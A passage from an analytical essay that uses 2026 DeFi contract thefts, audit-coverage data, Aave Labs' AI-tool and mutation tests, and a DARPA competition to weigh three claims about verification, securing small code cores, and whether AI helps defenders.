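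Even a long history without a theft can mislead. Suppose half of all contracts have an exploitable flaw. Thieves have a 50% chance each year of finding the flaw in a contract that holds a lot of money, but only a 5% chance in one that holds little, because few people examine it. After three years without a theft, the chance that the contract is flawed is 11% for the first and 46% for the second. Thieves can also find a flaw after developers have retired the code. In June 2026, they twice drained Aztec Connect, a retired system, taking roughly $2.2 million each time.

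### Which of the three claims can the record test?

DeFi applications mainly test claim (a), that more verification and tooling lower losses. But most of the 2026 losses are weak evidence about tools that check contract code. Gattermayer and colleagues found public audits that predated the theft for 68 of their 135 incidents. In 46 of the 68, the thief used a route that no audit had covered, and these accounted for 94.4% of the losses in the group. Without KelpDAO and Drift, the share was still 72.1%. The 20 thefts through audited parts cost $35.2 million, and the median age of the relevant audits was 18 months. Two of the three researchers work for ack3, which sells security reviews that go beyond the agreed code, and the team classified each case once, with no second reader.

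Attacks on things the audits didn't cover often resembled ordinary break-ins. At Resolv, which issues a dollar token, attackers used stolen credentials to move from GitHub through cloud systems until they could create tokens. At Polymarket, a betting site, the weakness was a third-party script on the web page. Other companies use the same kinds of accounts, scripts and cloud services, so this part of the record carries over most directly.

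Core infrastructure is the better test of claim (b), that developers can secure a small body of critical code. The thefts from Cork and Bunni fit Buterin's picture of a secure core with insecure edges. So does a test in which Aave Labs ran three AI tools on the third and fourth versions of its lending protocol. The tools reported 71 problems, 20 of them real and none serious. They were right more often in the less-reviewed code around the core.

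Aave Labs was judging its own code, and Balancer had also passed reviews before its theft, so a clean scan doesn't prove that no flaw remains. Aave Labs used a tool to plant 304 errors in four core contracts and check whether its tests would catch them. The tests caught 271, and the other 33 trials ran out of time. That is good evidence of careful testing, but it covers only the kinds of errors the tool planted.

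Success at this scale supports claim (b) for other programs of a few thousand lines, which might include the most sensitive part of an operating system's kernel. It provides almost no evidence about a kernel of 43 million lines. To benefit, developers would first have to separate a small core from the rest, and contracts offer little guidance on how to do that with a large program that people already use.

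Claim (c), that AI shifts the balance toward defenders, is the hardest to test on contracts because so many can't be repaired. AI may do better at defending ordinary software. *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a competition run by DARPA, a US defense research agency, in which AI found 77% of the planted flaws in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%. Both figures are far above the best scores on CyberChainBench, which uses real contract thefts, but the scores aren't directly comparable because planted flaws may be easier to find and the two tests judged repairs differently.
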